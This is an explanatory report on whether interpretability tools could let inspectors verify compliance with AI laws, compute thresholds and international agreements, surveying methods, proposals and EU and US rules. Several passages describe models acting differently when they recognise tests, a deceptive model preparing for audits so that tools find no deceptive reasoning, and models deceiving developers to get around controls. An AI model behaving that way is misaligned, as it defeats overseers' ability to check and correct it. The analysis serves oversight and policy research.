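# Whether interpretability can verify compliance with AI laws and international agreements

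## Interpretability, rules on AI development and verification

Interpretability is a group of methods for working out what a trained AI model represents and computes. Researchers study the model's internal numbers as well as its answers. They need these methods because people design how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

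Most interpretability research is meant to make models safer or to advance scientific understanding. Some researchers have proposed also using it to check compliance with the rules governments are writing on how companies develop AI. An inspector who could examine a model's internals might be able to tell whether its developer followed the rules. Whether this can work depends partly on the interpretability methods and partly on what the inspector would need to find out to check each rule.

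### How developers build a model

A language model is a very large calculation. Software cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. If a user asks about Paris and then about plutonium, the weights stay the same but the activations differ.

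Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The developer feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next, and calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the error. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Most training happens in pre-training, on a large and varied dataset. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, for example to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

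Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training, but regulators cannot ignore it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, improvements that developers make after pre-training can add as much capability as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute.

When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. This file does not normally contain a list of the training documents or a log of the machines used. Any such records the developer kept are stored separately.

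An outsider with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's weights and activations. Most interpretability methods require white-box access, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), but developers of the most powerful models often keep the weights private. An inspector would therefore need the developer's consent or the legal authority to examine them.

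### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or one multiplication. For most language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models N should count only the active ones.

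The European Commission (2025) works through several unnamed models in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute, C, is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model therefore took about 1.7 times as much compute as the larger one. An inspector who holds the weights can count the parameters, N, but the size of the file does not reveal the number of training tokens, D.

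Another method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved (utilisation). In the European Commission's example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%, so an outsider who has to guess this figure can be far off. The Commission accepts estimates from developers that are accurate to within 30%.

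Both calculations depend on agreement about what to count. Without it, two honest parties could give different totals for the same model. The Commission wants developers to include the compute they spent generating non-public synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded. It lets them leave out failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts only the compute used in the final pre-training run, and reports that no agreed standard exists.

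Legal compute thresholds are usually around 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

### Four interpretability methods

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, such as true and false statements, and records the model's activations on each. The researcher then fits a formula, often logistic regression, that separates the two groups, and applies it to new activations. Probes are fast and need little compute. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that when a probe detects deceptive reasoning, it may be a false alarm until someone checks by intervening on the model.

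Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty. A single unit in a network, a neuron, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one at a time tells a researcher little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that breaks activations into many features, each meant to stand for one concept. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature values f, then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. In the basic version, training minimises

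‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal contracts". The labels can mislead because many of the features may not affect what the model does.

Researchers use circuit analysis to find the subset of a model's components that produces a particular behaviour. They pick a narrow task, switch off one component (or replace its activations with those from another input) and measure how the output changes. They discard components that make no difference, and the rest form the proposed circuit. This gives evidence about causes because researchers intervene instead of only observing, but it is slow. Most current methods explain how the model produced one specific token, and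 the circuit they find may be only part of the computation.

Model diffing compares the internals of two related models, usually before and after further training, to find what changed. A researcher can run the same texts through both and subtract one set of activations from the other, or train a single set of features on the pair and look for those that matter in only one of them. Some newer work uses language models to do the analysis. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes one system that trains models to describe how fine-tuning changed them, and another that trains a language model to diagnose hidden backdoors in small networks from the raw weights. To use diffing, an inspector needs both the earlier and later models, and somebody has to establish that the earlier one is genuine.

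### Three families of rule

Compute-allocation rules govern how a developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, serving customers and other uses. For example, a rule might require a developer to use at least 20% of its computing power for safety research each quarter.

Training restrictions limit the data, methods or amount of compute that developers may use to train a model. A law might forbid them to train general-purpose models on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. Even writing such a rule is difficult. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises the problem of how much biological data a model trained on mixed data must include before the rule covers it, and adds that the amount used may be technically difficult to verify.

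The third family is international agreements to restrict frontier development. States might promise, for instance, that none of their known data centres will carry out a training run above a set amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes this as one of its policy goals, but acknowledges that the threshold is a stand-in. Ideally, states would instead approve dangerous projects based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for anyone to specify what a safety case should contain.

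These families overlap, since a treaty could include a data ban or a spending floor. They differ in who must be convinced of compliance. A domestic regulator can fine a company or get a court order against it, but a government that doubts a rival's claims has no such power over the rival.

### Verification, testing and enforcement

Verification means establishing whether a rule has been kept, to a standard another party accepts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover tries to show that it complied, whether or not it did, and the Verifier tries to check. What a developer knows about its own model does not count as verification until the Verifier has reason to believe it.

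Testing whether a model is safe is different from verifying that it complies with the rules. A model trained on banned data could be harmless, and a fully compliant model could be dangerous because the rules missed something. Many rules rely on safety tests, but good tests are not enough to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues give the example of a Verifier who has a perfect set of tests but cannot run them confidentially, or does not know about a hidden model that needs testing.

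Verification is separate from punishment. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and those states decide what to do. An AI Verifier would often have only ambiguous findings to report. For these, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the computers in question.

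The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, concludes that interpretability is inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to other parties. It describes checks on the amount and allocation of compute and the origin of training data as more promising, and lists audits, tamper-resistant records, hardware and whistleblowers as ways to carry them out.

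### False alarms, missed violations and proof of absence

Any check can lead an inspector to accuse a developer who kept the rule or clear one who broke it. Most methods produce a score, and the inspector chooses how high it must be to count as a breach. With a lower threshold, the inspector catches more violators but also accuses more innocent developers.

False alarms matter more when violations are rarer. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 models, 50 of which break a rule, with a method that flags 90% of violators and 10% of compliant models. It would flag 45 of the 50 violators and 95 of the 950 compliant models, so about two thirds of the flagged models would be compliant. A company might use such a method to choose which models to look at more closely, but a court or a foreign government would want a much smaller share of the flags to be wrong.

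A Prover who intends to cheat will look for the weakest check, so missed violations are not random. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification scheme is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its least reliable part. They note that methods that rely on sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

It is harder to prove that a model lacks a forbidden capability or behaviour than to prove that it has one. An evaluator needs only one successful example to show that a model can write working attack code, but showing that it cannot requires ruling out every prompt, tool and later round of fine-tuning that might bring the ability out. Statistics help only a little. If n randomly chosen test inputs produce no forbidden behaviour, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests that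 bound is 3 in 10,000, so a model that answers 100 million requests a day could still misbehave about 30,000 times a day. The bound also holds only if real requests resemble the test inputs. A random sample would almost never reveal a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

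One of the main arguments for examining a model's internals is that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. For this reason, Barez and colleagues list verifying absence among the tasks that most need an understanding of a model's mechanisms. But they also describe current explanations as often incomplete, and an incomplete search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the capability is absent. A probe may detect nothing because the property is missing, or because the model represents it in a form that the probe's training examples did not cover.

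Many of these rules are prohibitions, so verifying compliance requires proving that something is absent. This is partly true even of the 20% safety floor. A developer can show how many computing hours it spent on safety research, but the percentage is correct only if the total includes all of its computers.

### Three kinds of fact

Suppose a developer gives a regulator a model's weights and promises full cooperation. Some of the regulator's questions are about the finished model, such as how many parameters it has, whether it can help someone make a weapon, and whether it contains a backdoor. These questions may be hard to answer, but better methods could in principle get better answers from the same weights.

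Other questions concern the model's training history, such as which documents it was trained on, how many tokens the developer used and whether fine-tuning removed a safeguard. To answer them, a regulator has to infer the history from the finished model, and different histories can produce similar models. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that is open to misuse, where a stakeholder wants to know whether someone fine-tuned its safeguards away or whether they never worked well. Testing the model's behaviour shows the weakness but doesn't establish its origin. Mathematical and experimental work is needed to determine how much more an inspector could learn from the weights.

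The regulator may also ask about the developer's wider activity, such as what share of its chips was used for safety work last quarter, or whether it was training a second, undeclared model in another building. The chips involved may never have been used for the model the regulator is examining. Baker and colleagues treat checking this wider activity as a separate task, in which the Verifier must account for the use of known data centres and also look for hidden ones.

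## Proposals to enforce AI rules by inspecting models

Before most AI rules existed, researchers suggested checking compliance with them by examining models. The early proposals appeared in a research agenda and several blog posts, mainly by people who worried that advanced AI could cause human extinction. None includes an experiment in which an inspector used a model's internals to check compliance with a rule.

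### Company records and rival developers

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out 29 research directions that bear on the risk of extinction. The first is interpretability, which they compare to business record-keeping. Companies must keep records for bodies such as the US tax authority, which makes it harder for them to spend money on illegal activities. Critch and Krueger hoped that similar requirements for AI systems would let people detect dangerous patterns of reasoning before they led to harmful actions.

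In this comparison, the AI system takes the place of the company. The records would cover the system's own decisions, so they might reveal a dangerous plan. They would not show which data the developer used for training or how it used its other computers.

Critch and Krueger also ask how one party could understand a system that another party owns. The outsider would have to respect the owner's privacy, and might get so few chances to observe the system that it could ask only its most important questions. They leave both problems open, but suggest that governments could require AI developers to register and accept audits once they had enough data or processing power, just as some US farming regulations apply only above a certain land area or level of production. They expect many developers to stay just below any such threshold, as drivers do with a speed limit.

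Critch and Krueger warn that training a system to give explanations people find convincing may teach it to deceive people about its mistakes. They also warn that if inspectors publish all their tests, developers can learn to pass them without making the system any safer. The second warning is about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, but a published probe would have the same weakness. For high-stakes systems, Critch and Krueger advise inspectors to keep some tests secret.

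In a November 2020 post, Critch argued that technical progress has to come before rules. Critch uses the term "governance demands" for social and political pressure on developers, such as the demand that AI should be fair. Legislators usually pass a requirement only if it looks technically achievable. If the necessary techniques are ten years of research away, large companies can easily argue that the demand is impossible to meet. That argument is harder to make if the techniques are one year away, and harder still if they already exist. Researchers who publish a working method therefore make a future law more likely. Critch adds that they should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

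Critch's post rates ten areas of AI research by how much they would help to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Interpretability gets 8 out of 10, the joint highest score, though Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. Part of the reason is that institutions that use a lot of AI could become opaque to one another, and then find it harder to cooperate. Critch thought interpretability might help competing institutions and nations agree on treaties, and that this might turn out to be its most important use.

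Critch supports this claim with results from game theory. In one cited paper, which Critch wrote in 2019, the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Under certain conditions, they can prove enough about each other to cooperate where players without this access would not. These results are a good reason to want transparency between rivals, but they do not show that interpretability can provide it, because a model's weights are much harder to read than the source code of a simple program. A commenter on the post also ranked interpretability lower because lower-tech solutions were, in the commenter's view, already available.

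### Training restrictions and treaties

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments for the field's importance. Two concern rules, and each gets one sentence. The first, "enabling regulation", is that policymakers could regulate more effectively if they or the companies had tools to audit AI systems. The second, "enabling coordination/cooperation", is that developers would trust each other more if they could interpret each other's systems.

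Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours. A small discussion group then scored the arguments and ranked these two last. Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously, so at most they show that the group's interest in interpretability did not come from enforcement.

A follow-up to Nanda's list, posted in July 2022, develops both arguments and adds the claim about training restrictions. Its author suggests that if institutions agree to restrict training, interpretability may reveal properties of their models that show whether they kept the agreement. The post gives no example of such a restriction or property. If the agreement banned training on viral gene sequences, the property might be an internal feature that responds to those sequences.

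The argument about treaties starts from Critch's comparison of technology companies with drug companies. A company that wants to develop synthetic viruses must first show that it can handle them safely, then follow standard protocols and accept outside audits. Technology companies faced no similar requirements when they developed powerful algorithms in private. The follow-up argues that with adequate interpretability tools, regulators could write rules about how models work internally, and auditors could check compliance. If the tools worked on models in general, auditors could use them internationally to help enforce treaties. It acknowledges that tools alone would not create this kind of accountability.

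The author also expects interpretability to build trust less directly. A developer willing to make its models interpretable shows some commitment to safety, which gives others more reason to believe its promises. And if its released models are interpretable, the models it is still developing presumably are too. This last inference is weak, because a developer that secretly breaks an agreement has good reason to treat its released and unreleased models differently.

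Openness could also backfire. If rivals learned through interpretability how close they were to building very powerful AI, the leaders might neglect safety to win.

### What the tools would need to do

The July 2022 follow-up describes the tools in more detail than the rules. It calls for tools that are comprehensive, reliable and cheap, and that work on many kinds of model.

A comprehensive tool lets an inspector evaluate properties of the whole model, which is necessary for proving that something is absent. For regulation, the proposal also calls for tools that can evaluate a wide range of properties. A narrower range might be enough for an agreement between developers, but they would probably still want to examine each other's models in full.

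The author takes three possible standards for full understanding from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah:

- explaining what every neuron does, and showing that the explanation is correct;
- explaining every weight;
- rebuilding the network with handwritten weights, without consulting the original.

As of July 2022, nobody had met all three for an entire non-trivial network, although researchers had done so for small sections, such as the parts of an image model that detect curves.

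The author favours the auditing game as a practical test. One team builds a hidden flaw into a model, and another team tries to find and describe it. In this version, the second team sees only the altered model. An inspector who suspects a violation would be in a similar position, since the inspector may have no clean model for comparison and the developer may have tried to hide what it did.

Reliable tools have to work on different models and withstand attempts to fool them. The author mainly worries that a deceptive model might expect an audit and prepare for it. The model could reason deceptively for a brief period, store conclusions that lead to harmful actions, and later act on them without any deceptive reasoning for the tool to detect. Because of this risk, the author thinks an audit of a finished model would need nearly perfect tools.

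Nanda was more hopeful about such audits. A model gets no feedback on what its internal reasoning looks like, so even a very sophisticated deceptive model may be unable to evade an interpretability tool. That advantage could disappear if the developer used the same tool during training, because training would then favour models that get past it. A developer that wanted to cheat an inspector could run the inspector's tool itself and retrain the model until it passed.

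One proposal would allow a tool to reject some good models as long as it never passes a bad one. When a model fails, the developer has to fix it or train another, which might be tolerable within one company. Under a treaty, wrongly rejecting a model would mean accusing a state that had complied.

Inspecting a finished model takes relatively few resources because the auditor runs the tools only once. Inspecting it throughout training can take more, but the auditor might catch deception before the model learns to hide it. The auditor would also see part of the training history directly, which would be useful evidence about compliance with a training restriction, though that evidence would not come from the finished weights.

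Regulators would also need tools that transfer between architectures, the different ways of arranging a model's components. In 2022 the methods did not transfer, so researchers had to redo much of the work for each new design. Olah and colleagues had spent several years on a single model. The work might become easier if larger models use clearer concepts, if similar structures recur across models, or if AI takes over much of the labour, but these were all hypotheses at the time.

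Regulators could avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to use architectures that are easy to interpret, but the author considers this too restrictive.

### Building models for inspection

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want developers to make models interpretable by design, so that audits, certification, insurance and procurement can rely on evidence about what happens inside the models. They want this because training a model to behave well may leave unsafe or deceptive reasoning in place.

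Developers would build these models from separate modules and limit how many unrelated concepts each unit represents. "Audit hooks" would keep logs that nobody could alter, linking each decision to the circuit that produced it. An auditor could then check whether the circuits for detecting bias respond properly across demographic groups. An insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are before offering cover.

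Under this plan, an auditor would inspect a model with logging built in by its developer. Much of the evidence would come from those logs, so the auditor would need to trust the logging software too. The plan also includes "provenance tracking", which follows the lineage of representations within the model and does not list training documents.

The position paper *Interpretability as Alignment* proposes pilot audits of medium-sized open models as a next step. It acknowledges that current tools do not scale to the most advanced models, and it cites work suggesting that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well. It also warns of "explanation theater", convincing explanations that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence.

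The authors have a commercial connection to this kind of work. They wrote the paper at Lexsi Labs, formerly AryaXAI Alignment Labs, where Sengupta was an intern. Sankarapu has been chief executive of Arya.ai, the company behind AryaXAI, a product for explaining and monitoring AI models. siliconindia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety* describes AryaXAI's automated logging as a way to simplify compliance and audits. A rule requiring this kind of evidence could bring such products more customers.

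### Compute ratios

None of these proposals explains how an inspector could use a model's weights to check a rule that sets a compute ratio, such as the 20% safety floor.

ARCHES and Critch's November 2020 post both treat computing power separately from interpretability. ARCHES presents it as a possible trigger for audits. In the post, Critch calls for companies to be accountable for how they use computers in private. The example is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games without human data, suggesting that rules on data alone would miss some powerful systems. Critch wants developers to follow safety procedures that outsiders can audit, but does not suggest inspecting a model's weights to find out how a company used its computers. Later schemes for checking compute allocation rely on disclosure and outside auditors.

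### The argument in steps

Together, the proposals imply an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. Developers and states would accept stricter rules if they could check each other's compliance. This is an assumption about politics, which the game-theory results make plausible.
2. Breaking the rule leaves a trace in the finished model. To be established for each rule, starting from what its text requires.
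3. A developer that kept the rule would not produce a model with the same trace. To be established, partly by mathematical work on whether different training histories can lead to the same model.
4. Interpretability tools can find the trace in a large model, even if the developer has tried to hide it. To be established by experiments in which the researchers already know the right answer.
5. Inspectors who work independently reach the same finding. To be established by giving several teams the same model.
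6. Inspectors can examine the genuine model, and every other model the rule covers, at a cost that both sides accept. To be established from legal practice and from experience with inspections.

If all six conditions hold, inspectors can verify compliance by examining models. The conditions may hold for some rules but not others, so inspectors who can detect a banned capability may still be unable to verify a limit on training data.

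### Sceptical assessments

In June 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged interpretability inadequate for verification, noting that even developers have difficulty verifying many properties of their own models. This judgment concerns existing tools, so it may not hold for better ones. The Board did not consider whether a model's weights contain the information that verification requires.

The Board gave little evidence for this judgement. It cited a November 2023 report on outside scrutiny of language models and a book about American economic power, and presented no test results. Mauricio Baker, the lead author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took part in the expert roundtable that informed the brief, so the two publications' support for checks on computing power is not independent.

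Orgad and colleagues, who are interpretability researchers, argued in May 2026 that nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned without understanding its internals. But they described verifying that an AI's goals match human goals as an aspiration for now, and found that the field has no agreed standards for judging whether its methods succeed. At a 2025 workshop on putting interpretability to practical use, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. In one benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

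Orgad and colleagues list some practical successes. Several involve changing models, for instance by editing stored facts. Another is a safety audit in which Anthropic analysed the internal activations of its own model, Claude. Anthropic could use the results in its decisions without having to convince a regulator or a rival that they were correct.

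## What the rules require and whether a finished model records it

Whether breaking a rule leaves a trace in the finished model depends on what the rule requires. The EU and California have laws in force on the most powerful models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento have proposed several stricter bills, none of which had passed by early December 2026.

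### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These models, such as large language models, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the regulator, the European AI Office, on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, which an inspector could check against the model itself. It also covers where the training data came from, how the developer selected it, the reasons for the main design choices, and the compute and energy used. The obvious place to look for these facts about how the model was made is the developer's records.

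Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name the large public datasets they used. For text collected from the web, most developers must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content they took from each. If a developer leaves a news site off the list and the model can recite that site's articles, an inspector has some evidence of an omission, although the developer may have copied the articles from somewhere else. If the model recites nothing, the site may still have been in the training data. To check the ranking, the inspector would need to know how much the developer downloaded from every site.

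Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary because, according to Recital 104 of the Act, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. EU lawmakers therefore did not accept public weights as a substitute for disclosure. Their judgement was legislative rather than technical, but it counts against the idea that inspectors could do without the summary.

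The Act imposes further duties for models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches that total after about 16.7 trillion training tokens. If the developer stops at 16 trillion, the model stays just below the threshold. An inspector couldn't tell this from the size of the model file, and would need the token count or the hardware records.

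The compute total is a proxy for whether the model has "high-impact capabilities". A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Both disputes would depend largely on the finished model, so examining its internals could provide useful evidence, even though it could not determine the compute total.

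Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Most do this by following a Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies. Signatories agree to give evaluators adequate access to each model, which may include its activations where security allows. Evaluators could use that access for interpretability, but its purpose is to assess risks, not to reconstruct how the developer trained the model.

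### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus amendment. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

Model inspection is better suited to checking this rule than the training summary requirement, because an image model's weights determine what images it can generate. But the Act bans systems, and a system includes the software around the model. Two companies could run identical weights, one with filters that block sexual images of real people and the other in an app advertised for undressing people in photographs. An inspector who saw only the weights could not distinguish the two systems.

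An inspector may not need the weights to prove a violation. If the app produces a banned image from an ordinary photograph, that image is the evidence. Interpretability would be more useful to a company that wanted to show its model could not make such images, because behavioural tests cannot prove that.

### Explaining outputs under Article 13

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people for credit, to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose and limitations. The article is sometimes called a transparency or explainability requirement, but it does not call for interpretability in enforcement. Article 13 is law, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems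 to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes two related duties. Article 11 of the Act requires developers to document a high-risk system's design and logic. When a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to help make a decision, Article 86 requires it to explain the system's role to the people affected so that they can contest the decision.

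If a bank refuses a loan after using a credit-scoring system, it could use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input, such as income or missed payments, raised or lowered the score. SHAP works from the system's inputs and outputs, so the bank does not need to examine any weights. These estimates could help a loan officer or the applicant understand the decision, but a regulator could not learn from them which data or how much compute the developer used for training.

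Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods of this kind from 1 to 5 on properties that the law may require. Exact SHAP scored 5 for leaving out irrelevant factors but only 3 for covering the model's full reasoning. LIME, another popular method, scored 1 for stability because it can give quite different explanations for similar cases. The scores are expert opinion, not measurements, since ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers changed all of them. They caution that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

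Even a perfect explanation of a model's outputs, which would meet a legal duty to explain them, could reveal a breach of another law. Sovrano and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it correctly shows that a model discriminates against a group. If a bank used such a model, the developer could meet its duty to explain the outputs while the bank's lending remained unlawful. A probe, by contrast, might help a regulator decide whether a model contained a forbidden capability without making any particular output easier to understand.

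### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer can come under the law before a finished model exists. The FLOP count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large developers and have stricter duties.

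Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their weights and work with outside evaluators. If they break their own framework, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. What the state would have to prove depends on whether the broken promise was about the finished model, such as that it will refuse certain requests, or about the developer's conduct, such as testing for biological-weapons capability before release. If the developer skipped that test, the weights would be the same as if it had run the test and changed nothing.

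Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, is close to what interpretability researchers study. An analysis of the model's internals might help show that it was deceptive. But as Kodama and Chen note, the behaviour does not count as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to provoke deception. The state would therefore need to know when and where the model behaved this way, and whether the developer reported it in time.

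New York's RAISE Act is similar, but developers will have only 72 hours to report incidents and must write more detailed frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says Illinois has passed a frontier-AI law too. All three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so their regulators will mostly need company records.

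### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since a bipartisan group introduced it in July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) described an earlier version that would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version drops this provision and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), notes that an even earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, left deception of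 the developer out of its definition of a critical safety incident. The draft therefore omitted one of the few state-law provisions on a model's deceptive behaviour.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking. Under a licensing law, the government has to judge whether a model is fit for release, and inspecting the model could help with that. The government also has to find out whether anyone has released a model without approval, which examining the approved models would not reveal.

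The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. When they released an outline on 19 November 2026, Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. If a standard prohibited a capability, the evaluators would check whether the finished model had it.

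The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". To check a limit on growth, CAISI would have to compare successive models, know when the company finished each one, and be sure that the company had no stronger model it had not disclosed. To check a limit on inputs, it would need records of the compute, data or other inputs it had limited.

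CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. To enforce this, it would have to find out what the company's staff and AI agents did during development. The finished model might not show this, because a human team and an automated team could write the same training code and produce the same model. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models.

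### Rules on how developers divide their compute

No jurisdiction is known to require a fixed ratio of safety compute to capability compute. The EU Code of Practice comes nearest among the rules in force, but it commits signatories only to giving their risk-management teams appropriate resources.

The best-known voluntary commitment came from OpenAI, which announced a Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, the team's share of OpenAI's total compute would fall as the company acquired more. For example, if OpenAI had one unit of compute in the first year and doubled it every year, it would have 15 units over four years. A team receiving 0.2 units a year would get 0.8 units, or about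 5% of the total.

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A budget covers salaries as well as computers, so a company could meet this target by hiring many safety researchers and still give them little compute.

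OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get compute. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Outsiders learned this from staff rather than published accounts, and could not have found it in the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training before it made the promise.

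California's legislature is considering a legal limit on the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It leaves the percentage blank. The limit would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on this work in the previous 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

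A cap on research does not set a minimum for safety. If the cap were 50%, a developer could use half its compute for frontier research, 49% for serving customers and 1% for safety. But from July 2027 the bill would also let the California Office of Emergency Services set a minimum amount of compute for safety. If the office used this power, California would have a rule much like the 20% floor.

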